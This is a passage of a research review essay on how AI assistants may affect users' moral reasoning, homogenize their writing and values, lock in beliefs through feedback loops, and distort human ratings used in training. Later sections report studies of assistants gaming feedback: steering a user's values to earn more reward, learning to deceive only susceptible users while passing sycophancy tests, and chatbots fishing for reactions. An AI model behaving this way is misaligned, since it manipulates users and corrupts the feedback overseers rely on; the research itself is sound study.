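None of these studies tested how well people reason about values on their own after months of relying on an assistant. A trial could do so by combining the random assignment of the programming study with the three phases of the Norwegian one. It would need people who do not yet consult an assistant about personal decisions, because taking assistants away from regular users could miss changes that had already happened. Some participants should be about 16 to 20 and others over 40, to distinguish failing to acquire a skill from losing it.

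For six months, one group would take personal decisions to an assistant that recommends what to do. A second group would use an assistant that explains the considerations on each side but recommends nothing. This group would resemble the programmers who asked only about concepts. A third group would decide without AI. Everyone would work through unfamiliar dilemmas under supervision, with no assistant, at the start, after six months, and three months after the first two groups stopped using their assistants.

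Judges would score each person's reasoning without knowing which group the person was in. They would ignore the verdict, so that the trial did not reward people for sharing the judges' values. They could record whether the person noticed which values were in conflict, considered everyone affected, and could answer an objection. They could then change one fact, or reverse the roles, and see whether the person adjusted the judgment and could explain why. Participants would also keep a diary of real decisions, since someone might reason well in a test and still ask an assistant about everything at home.

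The trial would have to be large. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs roughly 15.7/d² people, where d is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. Detecting an effect as large as the one on the Trio quiz would take only about 29 people per group. But a general ability should change much less than knowledge of a library that people first saw an hour earlier, and detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 390 per group.

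Keeping people away from AI would be harder still. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the next pilot, despite stricter warnings. If a quarter of the group without AI used it here too, an effect of 0.2 would shrink to about 0.15, and each group would need about 700 people.

If Vallor is right, the people who received recommendations should reason worse afterward than those who decided alone, and those who delegated most should do worst. If the gap closed once the assistants were gone, that would suggest a lapse of attention instead, which is what Pedersen and colleagues suspect happened with the Polish doctors. If only the younger participants fell behind, because peers who decided alone improved, the assistant would have kept them from learning. If people put the effort they saved into harder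 questions, their diaries should show it, and they should do at least as well as others on the hardest dilemmas.

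## Writing, ideas and beliefs: do users become more alike?

People could keep all their skills and still become more alike. Researchers use the term "homogenization" for a fall in the variety of what people write, think or value. They have looked for it mostly in texts, which are easy to collect and compare. The evidence is strongest for writing style and weakest for values.

### Style

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts for *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; final version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). In one experiment, they had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all written before ChatGPT existed. The content stayed almost the same, but the texts became more alike in complexity, a combined score for how elaborate the writing is. The variance of this score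 fell by 21 to 50%, depending on the model and the texts. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so the typical distance from the mean shrank by about 11 to 29%. There were exceptions; for example, the abstracts became more varied when Llama 3 corrected their grammar and syntax.

Sourati and colleagues also tracked variety in Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts from 2018 onwards. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, variety began to fall, or fell faster, in all three. For stories and abstracts, but not for news, a rise in AI-written text helped predict a later fall in variety. These trends are weaker evidence than the experiment because other things also changed after 2022, and the abstracts had already been growing more alike for years.

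The researchers used their data on values for a different question, whether programs could still guess writers' values after an AI had rewritten their texts. They took 3,641 texts whose writers had filled in a questionnaire about their moral values, and trained programs to guess those values from the texts. The programs scored 0.640 on the original texts, where random guessing would score 0.521, and 0.578 on the rewritten ones, so they lost about half of their advantage over guessing. After the rewriting, they also tended to overestimate the writers' moral concerns, and in a separate set of texts they often mistook Republicans for Democrats.

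These writers' values had not changed, since the researchers had the texts rewritten. Homogenized writing can therefore make people seem more alike than they are. If the bookkeeper and her brother both had an assistant polish their messages, they might seem to agree about their father when they did not.

### Diwali, biryani and sushi

An assistant that suggests words as people write can affect content as well as style. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to draft an email to a boss asking for two weeks' leave. About half of them, chosen at random, received short autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o.

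The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them, on a scale where 1 means identical meaning. The Indians moved towards the Americans' natural style more than the Americans moved towards the Indians'. A program trained to tell the two groups' texts apart was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the leave request, which doesn't call for mentioning food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

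One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had AI suggestions, wrote about lights, sweets, family gatherings and "joyous celebrations", but did not mention worship. An essay on biryani written without AI explained how to cook it in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, while one written with AI praised its "rich flavors and spices".

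It is much less certain that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. The first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi. No Indians writing without AI chose sushi, but three with suggestions did. The first festival it suggested was always Christmas, which 3 of 24 Indians chose without AI and 5 of 36 chose with it, nearly the same share. These numbers are too small to show whether the suggestions had an effect, and someone who accepts "sushi" to get through a paid task may not like it any more than before.

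Participants also filled in a short version of Schwartz's values survey after writing. Agarwal and colleagues used it only to confirm that the Indians and Americans held different values, and found differences on eight of the ten. They did not report whether suggestions had changed anyone's answers, and a change after four short texts would be surprising. The survey might also miss the kind of loss seen in the Diwali essays, because a person could rate tradition as highly as before while coming to think of the festival in terms that would fit any holiday.

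### Similar ideas from different models

If many people ask AI assistants for ideas and get the same ones, their own ideas may converge. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to language models 50 times each. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two models from Alibaba both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

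Some of this similarity comes from answering the same question. Jiang and colleagues used randomly paired answers as their reference point, and these had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In Jiang's data, at least 61% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8. So the models repeat themselves, but less than the comparison with random pairs suggested.

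Neither paper shows that models are less varied than people. Human writers have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has collected a matching set of human metaphors to compare with the models'. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants, but suspected that most of them had used AI to write their answers.

Prompting can make models' answers somewhat less alike. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid whatever most models would say, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

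The Hivemind research measured models rather than their users, but experiments with people have had similar results. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes one in which ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) summarizes another, in which each person using ChatGPT came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas overlapped more because ChatGPT had offered similar ones to different people. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that such convergence can persist after people stop using AI. Its own experiments, on stories and scientific hypotheses, suggest that giving people more varied assistants helps preserve variety.

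None of these experiments measured values. A story's plot reveals little about what its author thinks is worth doing.

### Opinions and values

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) examined essays on whether money leads to happiness. People who relied heavily on a language model produced essays that took neither side 69% more often than people who wrote alone. When models edited existing essays about self-driving cars, the essays became more supportive of the cars. But the researchers think such texts misrepresent what their writers believe. If so, the texts are becoming more alike rather than the writers' opinions. The autocomplete experiments did find that people's attitudes can shift to match the text, but they measured the average shift, not whether people's views became less varied.

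*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that users' own value priorities shifted temporarily towards a personal focus after they interacted with one of three commercial language models. In Schwartz's theory, this means they gave more weight to values that mainly concern oneself, such as achievement and independence, relative to values such as tradition and care for others. All three models had the same broad effect, which is consistent with earlier findings that language models tend to express Western priorities.

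But the participants did not detectably converge on the same priorities. They did later become more alike in the magnitude of their value profiles, which is roughly how pronounced their priorities were. So this study offers some evidence that assistants shift people's values, at least for a while, but only a hint that they make those values more alike.

### How a belief could lock in

Small effects might build up if models learn from the people they influence. Companies train new models partly on what people write and which answers they prefer, and earlier models may have shaped both. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model of this feedback loop. Lock-in means that one set of beliefs or values dominates a population and is very hard to dislodge.

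The model has N members, one AI and N − 1 users, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. It could be the hours of help a day that men in the father's condition need. At every step, each member makes a new measurement, which is right on average but contains random error. A user's private average is the mean of her own measurements. Her combined belief also takes in what the AI reports:

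combined belief = (p × private average + λ2 × q × AI's belief) / (p + λ2 × q)

Here p is her confidence in her own measurements, q is the confidence the AI reports, and λ2 is how much she trusts the AI. When λ2 is 1, she trusts the AI's belief as much as her own. The AI forms its belief in the same way, from its own measurements and the users' combined beliefs, giving each user a trust weight of λ1. Users do not talk to one another.

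A user who adds the AI's report to her own measurements counts her earlier belief twice, because the report already contains what she told the AI. Combining the two would be sensible if they were independent, but here it makes her more confident than she should be. She then passes the extra confidence back to the AI, which treats it as new evidence and passes it on to all its users.

On each round trip, the users' confidence is multiplied by λ1 on its way to the AI, summed across N − 1 people, and multiplied by λ2 on its way back, so the echo changes by a factor of (N − 1)λ1λ2. If this factor is below 1, echoes die away and new measurements determine the outcome. Above 1, echoes grow exponentially while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so new measurements soon have almost no effect and the combined belief settles on an error.

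With 100 users and both trust weights at 0.05, the factor is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25, and after ten round trips the echo of an early measurement has about a millionth of its original weight. With both weights at 0.2, the factor is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, and after ten round trips the echo has about a million times its original weight. By then each user has made only about 20 measurements of her own.

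In the theorem as printed, the private averages fail to reach the truth above the threshold. That must be a slip, because a private average uses only the user's own measurements and always converges on the right answer. The proof is about the combined belief, and the result holds for that. A user could have all the evidence she needs to be right and still be wrong, because the echo outweighs it.

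The theorem doesn't cover how wrong she would be. If 100 users make independent errors, the locked-in belief depends largely on the average of their early measurements. The typical error of that average is a tenth of one person's, so the group might well settle very close to the truth. Lock-in is more dangerous if people start with a shared bias, because averaging does not remove it and new evidence arrives too late to correct it.

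### Trust in large groups

Popular assistants have hundreds of millions of users, and with 100 million users, trust weights just over 0.0001 would be enough to pass the threshold. But Qiu and colleagues point out that trust tends to fall as groups grow, so the threshold may still be hard to pass. For example, a poll of five million people may sway someone less than a talk with five friends.

Lock-in depends as much on the AI's trust in each user as on the users' trust in the AI. If the AI's trust weights always add up to 1, however many users it has, then (N − 1)λ1 equals 1, the factor is λ2, and lock-in occurs only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Whether the threshold could realistically be reached therefore depends on whether a company's training process treats agreement among more users as stronger evidence, which the paper doesn't measure. Qiu and colleagues also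 note that fact-checking, and abilities that AI acquires without learning from people, would work against lock-in.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, found a different threshold, in how quickly an AI updates. In their model, each person receives one piece of evidence at the start, and people then keep averaging one another's beliefs with the output of an AI that learns from those beliefs. Everyone ends up agreeing with or without the AI, so they measured how far the consensus lies from the average of all the original evidence. If the AI updates slowly enough, some ways of weighting its training data bring the consensus closer to that average in a wide range of societies. If it updates too fast, no weighting does so reliably, because the AI is mostly learning from beliefs it has already shaped. Separate AIs that each learned from one community,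 or about one topic, improved on having no AI.

### Simulated people and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues first tested their idea by having GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, simulate 100 people with different opinions on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model also simulated an authority, which received the group's opinions and gave each person its view. On all four questions tested, the group's opinions converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

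The instructions made this likely by telling the simulated people that the authority had expertise, that they themselves were keen to update their beliefs, and that they must take a clear stance. No one saw new evidence from outside the group. Language models also seem unusually prone to following one another, as the title of *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) suggests. Real people may behave differently. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review, describes research in which groups of AI systems lost variety over successive rounds, while groups that mixed people and AI stayed varied longest because the people kept introducing new ideas.

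Qiu and colleagues then analyzed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a free website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree with related concepts on nearby branches, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

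The variety of these concepts fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. When the researchers included concepts of every kind, variety fell in both groups. They suggest the increases may come from people discovering more uses for the models.

According to the model, variety should fall faster whenever a version trained on newer human data replaces an old one. On the main measure, the trend did turn downwards at all three version changes in the data. Other measures gave less consistent results for the last change to GPT-3.5. In an analysis that followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

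A new version could also change what people ask about for reasons unrelated to the loop, such as being better at some tasks. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early and say they don't yet know why the drops happened. They also assumed, but could not check, that OpenAI had trained the new versions on conversations like those in WildChat.

Even a clear fall in the measure would not show that users' values had converged, because the tree records the topics people discussed, not their opinions on them. If two users who had discussed different moral questions both began to discuss abortion, the measure would fall even if they disagreed about it completely.

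### What if there is no true answer?

In Qiu's model, lock-in is bad because people end up with a false belief about a number. The number of hours of help the bookkeeper's father needs has a true answer, at least roughly. There may be no true answer to whether she should put loyalty above independence, or the answer may be different for her than for her brother. The closest thing to a measurement here is the kind of evidence Nguyen relies on, such as the bookkeeper's relief, guilt or boredom as she lives by a value.

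The same equations imply that if different people have different right answers, the AI would pull their beliefs together even below the threshold. Qiu and colleagues don't discuss this problem. With 100 users and trust weights of 0.05, the AI's report would make up about 29% of each user's combined belief in the long run, however much experience the user gathered. This does no harm when everyone is estimating the same number, because the report becomes accurate too, but it moves each user towards the group's average when their right answers differ.

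Above the threshold, experience counts for almost nothing. That would be a loss even if no value were true or false, because the bookkeeper could be miserable for years without changing her mind about what she ought to want. It seems unlikely that people would disregard experience so completely in practice, because they can ignore an assistant's views about their own lives, and misery is harder to overlook than a noisy measurement.

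### When agreement is moral learning

Agreement about values is not always a loss. Most people now think slavery is wrong, and any measure of diversity would count the disappearance of the opposite view as a decline. Qiu and colleagues mention acceptance of slavery as an example of a harmful belief on which a population might converge. Both kinds of agreement would look the same on their measure, so a fall in variety alone doesn't show whether people have learned something or become stuck.

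In a guessing game described in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), players tried to find a hidden word, and each guess received a score. The average share of different words among the guesses was 0.86 for people working alone, 0.58 for groups of people and AI, and 0.37 for AI systems without people. Guesses became less varied over time in the mixed groups and in groups made up only of people, probably because players were getting closer to the word. The AI systems kept guessing within a narrow range even though their scores stayed low.

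Answers to moral questions can't be scored, but how people come to agree on them gives some indication of whether they are right. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a result by Golub and Jackson that, in a large network of people who learn from one another, the consensus comes very close to the truth as long as nobody has too much influence. If moral questions have better and worse answers, something similar may apply to them. Suppose thousands of families conclude, each after its own quarrel, that brothers and sisters should consult one another before hiring a carer. Their agreement is decent evidence that this is right, but if they all got the idea from one assistant, it is little stronger as evidence than the assistant's opinion alone.

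It also matters what people agree about. A shared rule that siblings should consult one another protects all of them, and they benefit when other families accept it too. There is much less reason for every family to rank loyalty and independence in the same order. *Deflecting the Value Compass* reports a shift towards a personal focus, which concerns this kind of ranking. The shift would be more worrying if it lasted and spread, because a change that relieves an exhausted daughter in one family could leave a father alone in another.

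The moral understanding that Hills describes matters for groups as well as individuals. Suppose the bookkeeper hires a carer for her father without telling her brother, who has stolen from their father. Someone who has learned only the rule about consulting siblings may still blame her. If everyone she knows has learned only that rule, from the same source, there may be nobody to object to the blame.

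## Human ratings in alignment: what they measure and what training on them rewards

The lock-in model assumes an AI learns from people it has already influenced. With real assistants, this could happen through the human ratings companies use to train preference models. Many raters presumably use assistants themselves, so a company may be aligning its next model partly with its last one. How much this matters depends on why the company wants the ratings.

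### What raters are for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for human raters. They can extend the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. They can provide evidence, either about facts, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether a word is offensive. Or they can have authority, as a "mini-legislature" whose choices bind the company because the raters represent the public, whether or not those choices are correct.

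Companies seldom make clear which role they want raters to play. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an exception. In it, the researchers stated that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they marked down applicants for the rating job who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In a project at Anthropic the same year, raters interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and the researchers hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne classes Anthropic's approach as using raters for evidence.

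Assistants' influence on raters would do different damage in each role. Suppose raters compare two answers to the bookkeeper's question about hiring a carer. One is that she was entitled to decide alone, and the other is that her brother should have had a say. Suppose years of talking to assistants have made raters favour the first.

If raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment, and the designers would have chosen the second answer, the raters have made a mistake. The designers can catch it by rating some pairs themselves. But designers use assistants too, and if their views have shifted in the same way as the raters' views, they won't notice the mistake.

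If a company uses raters to learn what the public thinks, raters influenced by AI assistants may still represent the public accurately, because assistants have influenced the public too. They mislead the company only if they have used assistants more than other people have, which seems likely of people who do online work for AI companies. On factual questions, this influence may improve ratings, since assistants can supply a lot of accurate information. It does harm when it gives raters the same mistaken belief, because a large group is more reliable than one person only to the extent that its members make different errors.

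If raters have the authority to decide, there may be no right answer for them to miss, but AI influence still harms their independence. A panel has a weaker claim to bind a company if the company's own product has shaped what the panel wants. Some influence is unavoidable, as it is for voters who read newspapers, but few voters get their news from the candidate, who is in the same position as the company here.

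### How easily ratings move

All three roles require ratings to reflect something fairly stable in the rater. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a trick that psychologists first used with photographs of faces. Fifty people read conversations and picked the better of two AI answers to each. They then explained their choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had selected it. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, an effect called choice blindness. One participant had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with the devil. The swapped answer did not explain this, but the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

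This does not mean that 91% of ratings are wrong, because participants made their original choices with both answers in front of them, and no company swaps the answers afterwards. Participants may also have had a preference but forgotten some of the unfamiliar text, and 40% showed some awareness of the trick. But people who can defend the opposite choice a moment later probably didn't care much about the first one. Wu also cites an experiment in which researchers shifted people's voting intentions by secretly reversing their answers to political questions. As in the autocomplete experiments, people may have come to believe what they defended.

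Ratings also change when nobody interferes. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to decide which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons over three to five sessions. Participants departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and most often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to simplify their reasoning over time by considering fewer facts about the patients, while others varied without any clear pattern. An AI should presumably follow a person's later judgment if she reconsidered, but not if she was tired, and her choices alone don't show which happened.

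The same person's ratings of chatbot answers can be extremely inconsistent. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two public collections of ratings and found one person who had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harmfulness, and a reworded version of the same request 0.

The researchers then simulated panels of five raters who voted on whether requests were harmful. When they removed the less consistent half of the raters, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent raters had rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistency did not cancel out.

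The paper's appendix counts 17 changed verdicts when only the more consistent raters voted, but also 11 when only the less consistent ones did, so some of these requests may just have been borderline. Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of requests. Someone who judged each request by how dangerous it was, regardless of theme, would therefore count as inconsistent. The analysis shows that the choice of raters can change a safety label, but not that the consistent raters were right. The researchers say it is an open question whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better models.

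People may also reward things they never say they want. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said was important in an AI's answers with their ratings of 29,347 answers. Length, formatting and the wording of refusals, which the survey had not asked about, were at least as closely linked to ratings as text-based measures of the qualities it had asked about. Still, people who said they cared about a quality tended to prefer models that other participants considered strong on it, and those who asked for shorter answers gave less credit for length. But a preference model learns from the text, and it can learn to favor features that people don't. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), features such as wordiness had a correlation of 0.36 with the choices of preference models and −0.12 with those of people.

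Researchers can also change ratings deliberately. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short stretches of driving in a simple video game, where a car earned points by collecting coins and reaching a goal. A stretch can earn many points through luck or a good starting position, or few points despite good decisions. Training people to judge either the points or the decisions made their choices closely follow that criterion. Displaying the relevant figures beside each stretch had the same effect, and rewording the question sometimes helped. The researchers wanted raters to behave as the training software assumes they do, and were not trying to change what anyone valued. Rating a driving game is also very different from rating advice about a brother. Still, the same people with the same aims can give different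 ratings depending on how they are taught to rate or how the question is worded.

### Why a shared shift is worse than noise

Training can tolerate a good deal of random error in the ratings. Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The usual formula for preference models then gives a gap of about 2.2 between the two answers' scores. If 10% of the ratings are reversed at random, the share preferring A becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and the gap shrinks to about 1.5. If 30% are reversed, the share falls to 66% and the gap to about 0.7, but A still scores higher.

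Wu found much the same in preference models trained on ratings that had been deliberately reversed. Reversing 10% of the ratings lowered a model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Halving the average gap required reversing about 16% of the ratings for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Errors in close cases did far more damage. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the models learned almost nothing useful. Hard questions about values may well be among the close cases.

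Influence from an assistant would not be random, though. Suppose raters are evenly split between A and B until their assistants make A more attractive to all of them, by 0.4 on the same scale. About 60% now choose A. Asking a million more people only measures the 60% more precisely. Raters also agree with one another slightly more than before, so a company that checks agreement will see an improvement. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that distressing work could also shift many raters' judgments in one direction, and show that averaging would not remove such a shift. Their paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, without data from raters.

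### Has using assistants changed raters?

No study has yet shown that long-term use of AI assistants changes how people rate answers for training. The experiments above show that ratings are easy to influence, so such a change is plausible, but they are not evidence that it has happened.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. In this month-long trial, 2,028 British adults were randomly assigned to versions of a Llama model that were more or less "relationship-seeking". The more relationship-seeking versions joked, confided and claimed to have feelings. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday. After the first conversation, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones on a 100-point scale.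 By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and partly because they had grown to like the reserved ones. Both seemed equally helpful throughout.

A month of use changed people's ratings, but they were rating how engaging their own chatbot was, not comparing answers to strangers' questions. The change also went against what the chatbot offered, so an assistant can influence people without making them prefer more of the same. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term ratings companies typically train on overstate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. Yet over the same month, participants became sadder about ending their conversations, and the relationship-seeking versions left people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Training on what people came back for would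 therefore have rewarded different behaviour from training on how much they enjoyed it.

Two other studies bear on the question less directly. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for their next such conversation. The researchers asked them immediately afterwards, so the shift may have been brief. *PRISM-X* (2026) resurveyed 530 people who had rated chatbots in 2023 and showed them what they had written then about how an AI should behave. They could say whether they still agreed and edit the text, and they changed about 57 characters on average. Surveying the same people again can show that they have changed, but not that AI assistants caused it, because many other things could have influenced them over two years.

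### When the AI can change the reward

If assistants can shift what people want, training might reward them for doing so. In this kind of training, a reward function gives each outcome a number, and the AI learns to maximize the total. Standard methods assume the function stays fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let it depend on the user's state of mind, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and moods. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value that a user in state θ places on the AI taking action a in situation s and bringing about situation s′. The action also affects the user's next state of mind. An AI can therefore raise its total by improving the user's situation or by moving her into a state of mind that is easier to satisfy.

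In a hypothetical example, a bookkeeper wants to make peace with her brother, which will be slow and painful. An assistant can help her do this at each of two steps, or it can use the first step to persuade her that she is better off without him and the second to tell her how well she is doing alone.

By her initial values, each step of help is worth 4 points, the persuasion −3 and the reassurance −6. Helping does not change her values, but persuading her does. By her new values, the persuasion was worth 5 and the reassurance is worth 9. The table adds up the points in three ways.

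| Scored by | Help twice | Persuade, then reassure |
|---|---|---|
| Her initial values | 4 + 4 = 8 | −3 − 6 = −9 |
| Her final values | 4 + 4 = 8 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| Her values at each moment | 4 + 4 = 8 | −3 + 9 = 6 |

Steering her scores very badly by her initial values but better than helping her by her final values, because the assistant shaped those final values. With moment-by-moment scoring, the persuasion lowers the assistant's score because she disliked it at the time, and helping still scores higher over two steps.

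With a third step, steering earns more than helping, 15 points to 12. Steering earns 7 fewer points than helping at the first step, but 5 more at every later step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of cases where the AI can change the user's values once and for all. If the average reward after the change is higher than anything the AI could achieve without it, then making the change earns a higher total under moment-by-moment scoring whenever the interaction is long enough.

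The numbers don't show whether the steering is wrong. Suppose the brother has been taking their father's money for years, and the bookkeeper keeps blaming herself for the rift. An assistant that persuaded her to stop chasing him might be helping her, and the table could be the same. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own examples, where a different story can reverse people's intuitions without changing the mathematics.

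Scoring an assistant by a person's initial values is not always safe either. If the bookkeeper had come to the assistant already convinced that she was better off without her brother, perhaps because of an earlier assistant, this score would reward keeping her convinced even if she began to miss him. Carroll and colleagues adapt another case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant scored by his initial values would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

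### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives an AI could have when its user's values can change.

| Objective | What counts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's values at each step | Often rewards influence |
| Final reward | Her values at the end | Rewards any influence that leaves her satisfied |
| Initial reward | Her values at the start | Can lock those values in, or push her into a life she will hate |
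| Natural shifts reward | The values she would have had at each step without the AI | Cannot aim for values better than those, and may still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her values at each step, provided they develop as they would have without the AI | May leave the AI with little it can do |
| Myopic reward | The present step only | Limits what the AI can do, and still rewards tricks that work at once, such as clickbait |
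| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still lead the user away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values she could come to hold | May permit nothing at all |

Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD allows an AI to act only if the result is at least as good as the AI doing nothing, by every set of values the user could come to hold. Among the permitted plans, the AI picks one that can't be improved by some of those values without getting worse by others. If doing nothing scores zero in the bookkeeper example, the rule forbids steering her, because that scores −9 by her initial values. But it also forbids helping her make peace with her brother if each step of that help scores −1 by the values she would have after steering. Those values count even if the assistant never intended to change her mind, because it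 could have talked her out of making peace.

According to Carroll and colleagues, the usual way of training assistants on ratings resembles the final reward, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. An answer can therefore earn a higher rating through flattery, an authoritative tone or a convenient omission. The comparison is loose, since a paid rater spends a minute on an answer, while a user's values shift over months. The researchers found no objective that avoided both undesirable influence and excessive caution, so designers have to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate or accept an AI that often does nothing. The researchers also point out that people help their friends acceptably without having solved this problem, so an imperfect compromise may be good enough.

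### Training on users' own reactions

A model can't easily tailor its answers to paid raters, because they mostly judge answers to other people's questions and the model has no information about who will rate it. When a company trains on thumbs-up clicks from users, the model can use the whole conversation to learn what pleases each kind of person.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this on small models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), with other language models playing the users. When the simulated users rewarded misleading or harmful answers, the models learned to give them. Even when only 2% of users did so, a model learned to recognize those users and behave badly only with them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change. Adding safety examples to the training or filtering out bad conversations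 worked in some settings, but in others it left the problem in place or made the manipulation subtler. The researchers chose how the simulated users would react, so the results show what training on such feedback can do, but not how often real people give it.

Later evidence from real users includes the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a smaller case, in which researchers trained a chatbot to earn "love" reactions. Users tend to give these as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The chatbot began saying goodbye more often, in one case at every turn, and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

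*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chatbot in public use, reports similar problems. Users often clicked thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, but seldom after a clarifying question. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped training directly on predicted clicks and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

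In these cases, the models exploited habits that users already had. Saying goodbye to get a heart does not change what anyone values. No study has found a deployed assistant giving users new values because those are easier to satisfy, as the assistant in the worked example does. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, where such a strategy would have more time to work, but the training was too unstable for them to learn much from it. The risk also depends on the feedback, since the standard preference model in the test on Claude did not favour answers that took over users' judgment.

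### Remedies and what they cost

Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for each purpose. People with medical knowledge could check facts about the father's condition, the company could set the assistant's tone, and a representative panel could settle how it handles contested political questions. This would keep a company from passing off its own preferences as the public's. But it takes more computing power, and somebody still has to decide how much weight each set of ratings gets when a kind answer and an accurate one differ.

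Checking raters for consistency is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 rating project would add $250. Testing whether rewording changes people's answers would bring the extra cost to 15–25%, and a full study with repeat sessions and interviews would bring it to more than 50%. These checks would catch the person who gave "Hello" three different scores, but not someone who has firmly adopted an assistant's view of family duty, because she would give the same answer every time.

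Statistical correction has a similar limitation. The method in *BA-DPO* (2026) estimates each rater's biases and removes them from what the model learns. According to its ethics statement, ratings reveal such biases only "up to a common offset". The method can therefore detect that one rater likes flattery more than another does, but not that all of them like it more than they used to. Developers must also decide what counts as bias rather than quality, and keep estimates of each rater's biases, which the paper recommends treating as personal data.

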